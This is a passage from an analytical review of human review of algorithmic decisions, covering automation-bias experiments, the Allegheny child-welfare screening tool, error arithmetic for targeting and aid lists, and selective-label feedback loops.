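Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, give a more mathematical account that classifies arrangements by what the human can contribute. They treat the human as the oracle in an oracle machine, which in computability theory is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. They then count the "real" queries, meaning those whose answers can lead to different outputs. An emergency stop doesn't count as an output.

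"Trivial monitoring" involves no real queries. The input alone fixes the result, so the machine computes a total function, and the human can only let it through or halt it. In "endpoint action", the machine makes exactly one real query, at the end, and outputs the answer. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program converts a problem into a single question for the oracle. "Involved interaction" allows more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, and corresponds to the more powerful Turing reduction. For example, a driver who can only accept or reject a suggested route is a trivial monitor, and one who picks from several routes takes an endpoint action. A driver who says she wants to visit her sibling and then discusses dates, luggage and trains is taking part in an involved interaction.

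The officers in both invented cases are trivial monitors by this standard if they can only approve or refuse. The label is a little unfair to the strike officer, whose refusal would save five people, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping a system may be a crucial safety role. They also classify the SCHUFA case as trivial monitoring, because a lender who considers only the score does nothing a machine could not do.

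One argument for involved interaction in high-stakes uses is that it gives the human more chances to add knowledge and spot mistakes. But it has drawbacks, including fatigue. After a long exchange between human and machine, it may also be impossible to work out which contribution caused an error.

The people affected barely appear in this scheme. Chiodo and colleagues mention a proposal to include patients alongside clinicians as "co-reasoners" in medical AI, but otherwise they mostly treat the people affected as "decision subjects" whom the human in the loop should safeguard. In their improved version of credit scoring, the system prompts the reviewer to say what information could substitute for a missing credit history, though the applicant would probably know.

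The mathematics allows the system to question the person affected directly. Asking the drought-stricken family once whose phone number this was would have been more useful than any number of queries to the programme officer. An army can't use this solution, because it can hardly ask the people in a warehouse whether they are fighters before deciding to bomb it.

### Who takes the blame?

Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The nearest operator protects the technological system at their own expense, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The operators had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level and had inferred it from a tank that stayed full throughout.

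In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before it. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But she alone, and not Uber, faced criminal liability.

Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents. The Therac-25 overdoses, by contrast, became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. This limit matters for people at a distance. If the warehouse strike makes the news, the officer may take the blame for bad data that he could not check. The family left off the aid list has no accident to report, so anyone involved may not be blamed at all.

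The concept is also mainly about fairness to operators, a focus Ji criticises as typical of research on human oversight. That research identifies real problems, such as over-reliance and weakened judgement, but usually focuses on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person subject to the judgement still has room to understand, question and reshape it. Research on "recourse", meaning how someone can reverse an unfavourable decision, treats affected people as agents, but Ji objects that it starts too late, after others have decided what counts as a good outcome.

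This seems broadly right as a description of the research, and Wilson and colleagues similarly note that people rarely describe decision subjects as "in the loop". It describes the law less accurately, since the GDPR gives the right to human intervention to the person whom the decision concerns. Ji's remedy also demands a lot of the families here. Ji is mostly interested in people who make large choices about their lives with AI, like the guard, whereas the drought-stricken family was never offered a choice.

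### The case for the principle

Supporters of human review could fairly reply that its purpose is to keep a lawful decision-maker responsible and to provide a last chance to stop, and that these criticisms fault it for failing at something else. Courts can question an officer, unlike a targeting system, about what he knew and why he approved a strike. Responsibility also involves prevention as well as punishment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. The EDPS calls real-time review a "critical window" because a human can still intervene before the output takes effect.

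A human reviewer may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles, including correcting errors and bias, providing resilience when a system fails, justifying decisions, protecting dignity and ensuring accountability. A reviewer can be good at some of these and bad at others, and none requires her to represent people who are absent.

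Another argument, cited in *Strange Loops* (2019), concerns equality. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that decision-makers and the people they judge should in principle be able to change places. Software can't change places with a defendant as a human judge could. This would justify human judgement even if machines made fewer mistakes. But the argument is about citizens of a democracy, and it is weaker for a foreign aid official and a family in a drought district, or for an officer and civilians on the other side of a war.

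The modest defence is sound, but a power to stop helps only the family beside the warehouse. Lawmakers and advocates often expect more of human review. Article 14 of the AI Act says human oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which Chiodo and colleagues think might take a superhuman reviewer. Sanders (2023), in *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI*, wants welfare agencies to borrow the principle from the military and apply it to both frontline workers and the people they serve. His cautionary example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments. Before Robodebt, compliance officers contacted recipients whose payments looked wrong and tried to sort out the discrepancy. They could do so because they knew whom to contact, whereas the programme officer's only number for the drought-stricken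 family is the cousin's.

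## How often do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

In 2019, before his survey of oversight policies, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested whether reviewers do what lawmakers expect of them. They hired 554 crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, to read short profiles of criminal defendants and predict how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Some of the crowdworkers also saw a risk assessment algorithm's prediction. Their predictions were more accurate than those of the crowdworkers who didn't see it, but less accurate than the algorithm's own.

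The participants could not tell when the algorithm's predictions were right and when their own were. Seeing the algorithm's predictions also led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) contrasts this with a crowd experiment by Dressel and Farid in which race did not seem to influence people's judgement. In a second study in 2019, Green and Chen added loan decisions and tried several ways of presenting the advice, such as explaining it or asking people to make their own prediction first. Some of these improved accuracy, but none led people to adjust their reliance on the algorithm to how well it was performing.

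Reviewers can also fail by trusting a system too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. A reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error but also discard every correct output, so a high catch rate alone does not show that reviewers are judging outputs well.

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. People commit the first when they act on bad advice from the system, as the officer does in approving the strike on the warehouse. They commit the second when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as the programme officer does in never looking for the family at rank 13,200.

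### When the advice is wrong

The most direct experiments plant errors and measure how often reviewers accept them. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in the journal *Radiology*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists could see the images but could not question the patients. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct only about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%.

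Human reviewers still miss errors when the system is a large language model. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of them, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. That group's diagnostic scores averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the group given sound advice.

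In other experiments, people followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three studies in the Netherlands, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs from another source. These studies are a narrow test of automation bias, since people may rely too heavily on both.

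Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in their second study, again with no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice. They did not find it among the civil servants, who took part soon after a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits. The researchers suggest that the scandal had put the civil servants on their guard, which is plausible, but the study could not test this explanation.

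For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a system that discriminated by gender or one designed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The bias would also have been hard to spot one applicant at a time, because each biased recommendation can look reasonable by itself.

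### Identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants did a military task, identifying aircraft with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most.

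In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet identified an aircraft, received advice and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

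This counts against a common expectation that soldiers would be especially likely to defer to AI because they work under time pressure and may know little about it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The academy also selects its cadets, and fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey. The test also did not reproduce the pressure on an officer who has a long list of targets and a commander waiting.

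People can also die when reviewers distrust a system that is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), the largest review of experiments comparing people, AI and the two together, pooled 370 results from 106 studies. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, and people working with AI tended to do better when the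 task was to create something.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but adding a person tended to worsen performance when the AI was better. The second situation is likely to become more common as models improve.

That would not make review pointless, because a system that is better on average can still be badly wrong about one household. But as a system makes fewer errors, its reviewers become less likely to notice those that remain. In an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

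### The call workers of Allegheny County

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones a hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker gathers information and recommends whether to investigate the family. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. It labels an investigation "mandatory" for the highest scores, but supervisors can override this.

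For more than a year, a technical glitch gave some reports the wrong score, often because the software read a zero for families that did have a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses this glitch to compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. The data cover 27,575 records, one for each child in a report, from before and after the tool was introduced.

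Workers investigated 66% of all cases the tool labeled mandatory and 57% of those it labeled mandatory wrongly. They were better at noticing when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Visits to the families mostly supported these choices. Social workers later provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

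These figures do not give a true catch rate. An "error" here means a difference between the displayed score and the corrected one, which may itself be wrong about a child, and some families wrongly labeled "mandatory" may have needed a visit for other reasons. Still, the workers did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among cases with the same displayed score, they investigated those affected by the glitch at a different rate from the rest.

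Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, assuming it would investigate every report scoring 15 or more. Under that rule, the county would have investigated Black children's cases at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children's. The actual gap, with workers deciding, was 9 points. After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*.

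| Who decides (corrected data) | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held, but the table also shows that the disparity in the workers' own decisions barely changed when the tool was introduced. They reduced a disparity that the software would have created if it had decided alone, which the county says it never does. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that call workers now have to mitigate the biases of a tool meant to improve their decisions.

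A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since Cheng and colleagues accept that greater need in one group could justify more investigations. It is unclear whether the workers were also more accurate than the tool alone. In the original data, the tool was right 51.0% of the time and the workers 46.5%, but the corrected figures are 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either was more accurate.

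### Did hearing the caller make the difference?

Unlike Green and Chen's crowdworkers, the Allegheny workers had heard or read what the caller said, most of which the tool did not use. If this independent evidence explains their success, the result may not carry over to reviewers who see only the system's inputs.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for this explanation. The researchers observed or interviewed 13 call workers and supervisors over about 37 hours. The staff said they overrode the tool mainly because of the details and circumstances of an allegation. In one case, a high score seemed to reflect the record of a child's father, but the call worker knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative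 whom the score did not account for. Workers also suspected that some families had high scores only because separated parents kept reporting each other.

However, Kawakami and colleagues visited in 2021, more than three years after the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, so they did not see anyone catch a glitch. During the glitch, workers could also open the county's records and find the entries that the software had misread. They may have caught many errors this way without the caller's help. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention that workers' experience of making these decisions before the tool existed may also have helped. Consistent with this, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the scores.

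It is reasonable to infer that hearing the caller made the difference, but the evidence doesn't show this directly. To test it, researchers would have to give some workers the score and records but withhold the call, which would be hard to justify when the cases involve real children.

The distinction matters for the drought-stricken family. The programme officer could check the original phone records and find that the software had read them correctly, because the mistake is in what the records are taken to mean. To catch it, she would need to hear from someone who knows the family. Reviewers in Allegheny usually don't speak to the family either, but they do hear from a caller who knows the child.

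In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial in a large Colorado county that used a similar tool and the same order of events. The trial followed 4,681 children whom callers had reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers heard the full allegation read aloud. For about half of the families, chosen at random, they could then look up a risk score based on past records but not on the current allegation.

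Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. On a combined measure of harm, the improvement was 0.05 standard deviations and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score prompted them to consider how a family's circumstances had changed, and they did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores.

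The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not, so it mainly shows that software can help people who already have good information. It had no group where the software decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimate by simulation that such a group would probably have done worse than the teams with the tool. If so, the trial is one of the exceptions to the average that Vaccaro and colleagues found, in a setting where the workers knew things the software did not.

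### Attempts to improve the reviewer

Explanations are the most popular remedy for missed errors. Many designers expect reviewers to spot bad advice if the system shows its reasons or its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found that neither significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if the Allegheny tool had displayed the records behind each score, workers might have discovered the glitch, but they might also have trusted the summary and stopped checking the originals.

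*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing", which includes making people wait for the AI's suggestion or decide for themselves before seeing it. Among 199 participants, those who used these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who got the suggestion with a simple explanation, but people disliked the designs that worked best. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) tested a milder version, an extra button between the user and a language model's answer. People asked for the answer less often, even on topics where the button did not appear, so forced pauses can also discourage people from using advice they need.

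Another approach is to hold back advice when the person probably doesn't need it. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), crowdworkers judged the risk posed by 50 defendants and saw the algorithm's assessment only when it was likely to be more accurate than their own. They did better than people who received the advice every time. But the method relies on software to predict its own errors, which it could not do for the cousin's phone number.

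Training has produced mixed results. The West Point cadets had studied AI and did well, while the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice. A short course might even do harm, since Horowitz and Kahn's survey found the most automation bias among people who knew a little about AI. But the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course.

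Practice with real failures may be more useful than lectures about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had engineering students run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Half of the students saw the aid fail during training, and the others only heard that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong one. Airports use a similar method on the job, projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. An aid agency could likewise add households with known errors to a list to measure how many its officers catch, though only for the kinds of error it included.

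Workload and accountability also affect how often reviewers catch errors. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research finding that automation bias fell when people had less to keep in mind, and that people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly. A manager can make the programme officer accountable at no cost, but giving her more than an afternoon to review 10,000 names means paying for more of her time.

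For current AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, there are more proposals than measurements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who face constant requests for permission stop reading them. It recommends deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue, but as a position paper it does not test these measures. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, small groups had 20 minutes to check a language model's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The workshops did not measure how many grading errors the groups caught.

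### People missing from the experiments

Almost all of these studies measure how well reviewers judge the cases they are shown, such as a radiologist's mammograms or a cadet's aircraft, where the researcher knows the right answer. Errors of omission appear mainly when the system scores a case too low but the reviewer still sees it. The family at rank 13,200 would not appear in such an experiment, because its name never reaches the programme officer.

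Unlike the aid agency, Allegheny has a person consider every report, whatever its score, except in cases that the law decides automatically. Workers investigated around 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores. They were best at correcting scores that were too low, which they could not have done if the county had sent them only the high-scoring reports.

The Colorado trial comes closest to including people who have no contact with the system. Families whom the teams decide not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them. Grimon and Mills could still count harm to these families' children because they linked every reported child to statewide hospital records. But the trial included only children who had been reported.

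The military experiments leave out more. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's task succeed by identifying aircraft correctly. An officer could identify warehouses just as accurately without learning that a family lived next door to one, so this measure doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice people near a target.

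## Why do errors about absent people go unseen?

A careful reviewer can miss nearly every error about absent people if nothing in the file reveals those errors. The worked examples use simple arithmetic to show how, and their numbers are assumptions unless credited to a study.

### Review with and without independent evidence

Suppose a targeting system nominates 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are wrong. The officer who reviews them has independent evidence, such as fresh drone footage, and rejects 60 of the 100 wrong nominations. He also mistakenly rejects 45 of the 900 right ones. Of the 895 buildings he approves, 40 are wrong, so his review cuts the error rate by more than half, from 10% to about 4.5%.

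More generally, let p be the share of nominations that are wrong, d the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of right nominations that he rejects. Then:

Share of approved nominations that are wrong = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In the example, p = 0.10, d = 0.60 and f = 0.05. Without the footage, the officer would see only the system's own file. If the wrong files look just like the right ones, he can't reject them at a higher rate. With d = f = 0.05, he rejects 5 wrong nominations and 45 right ones, and 95 of the 950 he approves are wrong, which is still 10%. If he rejected half of all nominations, there would be fewer wrong strikes, but only because there were fewer strikes, and rejecting half at random would work just as well.

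According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring requires the ability to detect relevant cues, and here there are no cues to detect. The EDPS considers oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, and this officer could hardly meet that standard, however conscientious he was.

The formula borrows from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to reviewers looking for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory measures people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case separately from their readiness to raise an alarm. Either can produce a high d, so d means little without f. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested language models as reviewers. A model that reviewed its own answers caught a larger share of errors than any other reviewer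 in the test, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy.

Researchers can test whether a human reviewer has independent evidence. In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues pair cases with nearly identical software inputs and repeatedly swap the expert's decisions at random within each pair. If the expert knows nothing beyond those inputs, the swapped decisions should fit the true outcomes about as well as the original decisions do. They applied this test to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The decisions contained information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall. But the test requires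 the true outcome of each case, which armies and aid agencies often don't know.

The reviewer's evidence also has to be strong enough to change the decision. Suppose the army strikes whenever it is at least 70% confident that a building is in military use. The software's estimate for the warehouse is 95%, and an informant's doubts lower the officer's estimate to 80%. He has evidence that the software lacked, but he still approves the strike because 80% is above the threshold.

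Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that the value of consulting a human equals the expected gain from the decisions that the human's information changes. They combined a chest X-ray classifier with readings by five radiologists for five conditions, giving 25 reader-condition pairs. When correctly finding a condition and correctly ruling it out counted equally, readings that improved the prediction more also tended to improve the decision more. When correctly ruling it out counted five times as much, the same readings had no estimated decision value in 18 of the 25 pairs. An organisation that sets a confidence threshold therefore also sets, perhaps without realising it, how much a reviewer's doubts can matter.

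### The households below the line

Reviewers of an eligibility system normally read only the list of people it selected. Suppose 20,000 of a district's 100,000 households are eligible for aid, and the agency can pay 20,000 households.

| | Eligible | Not eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Not selected | 4,000 | 76,000 | 80,000 |

A perfect reviewer of the selected list would find all 4,000 inclusion errors and none of the 4,000 exclusion errors. Her work might still help some of the excluded families if the agency offers the 4,000 freed places to the next households in the ranking, since some of these will be eligible. But a family whose score is badly wrong may rank too far below the cutoff to benefit.

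The other route is for excluded families to complain. If 25% of the 4,000 learn of their exclusion, 20% of those appeal and half of the appeals succeed, the agency corrects 100 errors, or 2.5%. (These figures are illustrative, not measured.) Even if every appeal succeeded, the total would rise only to 200, because most of the families never learn of their exclusion and most who do never appeal. If every excluded family learned of the decision and the other rates stayed the same, the total would rise to 400.

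Official error statistics can leave out the same people. In SNAP, the main US food assistance programme, the payment error rate measures overpayments and underpayments to households that receive benefits. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in a month. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000, for an error rate of 6%. The rate would still be 6% if the state also wrongly denied $1 million to families who qualified.

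Under a 2025 law, states where this rate is 6% or higher must pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027. The US Department of Agriculture put the national rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62% (USDA, 2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, reports that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits. CBPP (2026) adds that denying such families does not count towards the rate. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* describes a separate measure of wrongful denials, terminations and suspensions, but neither measure would include a family that never applied.

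### The price of a thorough check

One person would need about 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work, to review 1,000 nominations at 20 minutes each, but 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each.

Suppose the long review includes a search for independent evidence and catches 60% of wrong nominations, while the short one catches 5%. If 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, the long review catches 55 more of them, and each additional catch takes about six extra hours. If the system improves until only 10 are wrong, each additional catch takes about 60 hours. Thorough review therefore looks less worthwhile to a manager as the software improves, even though a wrong strike does as much harm as before.

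More time helps only if the reviewer uses it to check something outside the file. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites one state where experienced caseworkers took under five minutes per case to check income alone, while broader checks would have taken about seven and a half. At seven and a half minutes each, the programme officer would need 1,250 hours to review her 10,000 names, and she would still have no independent evidence.

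AI could make document checks much cheaper. In Chohlas-Wood's simulations of SNAP, under his main assumptions, review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined risk scores with AI that flags specific discrepancies. He assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that reviewers would correct 80% of those, so 64% of visible errors would be corrected. But he also assumed that the AI would miss every error that leaves no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. If half of all errors left no trace, checking the flags would correct only 32% of the total.

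### When the formula misleads

The formula gives an average, which can hide a group that the reviewer serves badly. The first officer, for example, caught 60 of the 100 wrong nominations. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 buildings are in a city he knows well and 100 are in a rural area he doesn't.

| | City | Rural area | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong nominations | 60 | 40 | 100 |
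| Wrong nominations he rejects | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Right nominations he rejects | 42 | 3 | 45 |
| Share of approved nominations that are wrong | 0.7% | 37.4% | 4.5% |

The overall result is still 4.5%, but more than a third of the building approvals in the rural area are wrong. An army that reported only the overall result would have no reason to send anyone there.

A second reviewer may not help either. If the second officer also catches 60% of the wrong nominations that reach him, independently of the first, only 16 of the original 100 remain. But if he reads the same file and has the same blind spots, all 40 that the first officer missed get past him too. If in that case he also rejects 5% of the remaining right nominations, the share of wrong nominations on the list rises slightly, from 4.5% to 4.7%.

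Adding reviewers can increase the share of cases that a group misses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average. When the researchers used majority votes, the miss rate rose as they increased the number of votes from one to seven. If each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding people makes a wrong majority more likely.

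That experiment also shows that a reviewer's d can change. People miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing the item fell from 50% to 1%. A reviewer who has just read 99 good files may therefore be less likely to reject the bad one that comes next.

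*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between rare and common items from 29 publications. People were about as good at telling the items apart from everything else when they were rare, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. This shift in threshold was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies tended to find bigger effects, which may reflect publication bias. The shift was larger when people learned after each item whether they had been right. Few reviewers of aid or strike lists get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem for them.

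Like the aircraft identification experiments, the formula also takes no account of people near a correctly identified target.

### Selective labels

An organisation often sees results only for the cases it acted on, which limits the mistakes it can later discover. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this problem, using "label" to mean the recorded true outcome of a case. For example, if a judge releases a defendant on bail, the court finds out whether he returns for his hearing, but if the judge keeps him in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have returned.

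In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes running into this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made small loans. He wanted to compare software with the company's loan officers, but he had repayment records only for applicants the officers had approved. D'Amour points out that a bad loan costs the lender money, while a mistaken refusal mostly hurts the applicant.

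The drought-stricken district has the same gap. Suppose the agency interviews all 20,000 recipients after paying them, finds that 16,000 were eligible, and reports that 80% of its payments went to eligible households. The interviews contain no information about the 4,000 eligible families it left out, so the agency would report the same 80% if it had left out 40,000.

Statistical methods can narrow the gap but seldom close it. If software would approve 100 applicants whom loan officers turned away, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose work D'Amour was commenting on, show that a randomised trial can compare human decisions made with and without AI assistance. The same trial yields only a range of possible results for software deciding alone.

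*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets single estimates by adding two assumptions. The first is that, among people with the same recorded details, whether the outcome is known is unrelated to what it would be. The second is that every kind of person has some chance of having their outcome observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because people whom decision-makers always turn away never enter the data. Households that depend on a richer relative's phone could easily be such a group.

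### How retraining repeats the error

The problem gets worse when an organisation uses these records to update its software. In what computer scientists call one-sided feedback, the system receives the true outcome only for cases it predicted would be positive, then uses those outcomes to make its next predictions.

Suppose a tenth of the district's households are herders, whose phone use differs from everyone else's. The agency starts with a survey of the whole district, and by chance the few herders in it are better off than most herders. The software therefore estimates that herders are slightly too well off to qualify, and none of them receives aid. The agency visits only recipients and uses what it learns to retrain the software. After ten rounds, it has far more data about everyone else but the same few interviews with herders, so the software's estimate for herders has not changed.

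Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, prove that a system can keep wrongly rejecting a group because it never gathers the data to correct itself. In their example, a tenth of cases share no features with the rest, and their true value is slightly above the cut-off. With a probability that does not shrink over time, the system's first estimate puts them below the cut-off, and the total loss then grows with every round. The proof concerns groups close to the cut-off, so each wrong decision is a fairly small mistake by the system's own measure. A large gap would be more likely to show up in the initial survey, if the survey included enough herders and measured their poverty correctly.

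Feedback can also draw too much attention to one place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a city with two areas and one police officer. Each day the officer visits one area and records any crime he finds. His chance of visiting an area equals its share of all recorded crime. In one example, he has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to the first area and an 11% chance in the second. If he starts by dividing his time equally, the next recorded crime has a 52% chance of coming from the second area. Each crime he records there makes him a little more likely to return and find more. In the long run the model sends him only to the second area, although the fair split would be close to half and half.

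Residents can largely correct this by reporting crimes. If reports and patrol findings carry equal weight, and people in both areas report crime at its true rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area 46.4% of patrols, close to its fair share of 47.6%. But if residents of the first area never report anything, the formula again sends every patrol to the second.

This model of policing is simplified, and the consequences differ for aid, where the harm is being overlooked. Still, it shows how much can depend on whether people outside the system can report what they know. An army could create a similar loop by sending its drones mainly to districts where earlier searches had found suspicious buildings, and people there would have few safe ways to tell the army it was wrong.

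### Breaking the pattern

An organisation can correct for how often it looks in each place. Ensign and colleagues suggest that if police go to an area 90% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there. In simulations using data from Oakland, California, this brought the patrols close to the true crime rates. But reweighting needs at least some observations from everywhere, so it can't recover information about herders whom nobody visits.

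Another approach is to accept some cases that the software would reject, to learn about them. An old proposal, called "apple tasting", randomly turns some negative predictions into positive ones. Jiang and colleagues instead give people the benefit of the doubt when the software is uncertain about them, so a group with little data gets more chances at first. In the herders' case, the agency would pay some of them despite their scores, interview them and discover that it had underestimated their poverty.

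But money spent on learning might go to households that turn out not to need it. Insurers face a similar choice when deciding which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) explains that many always investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk of fraud and never those with the lowest. This catches known kinds of fraud but makes it harder to learn about new ones.

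Gathering the missing information without changing the decision can be cheaper. SNAP auditors, for example, re-interview a random sample of recipients and collect new information about them. An aid agency could do the same for households it left out.

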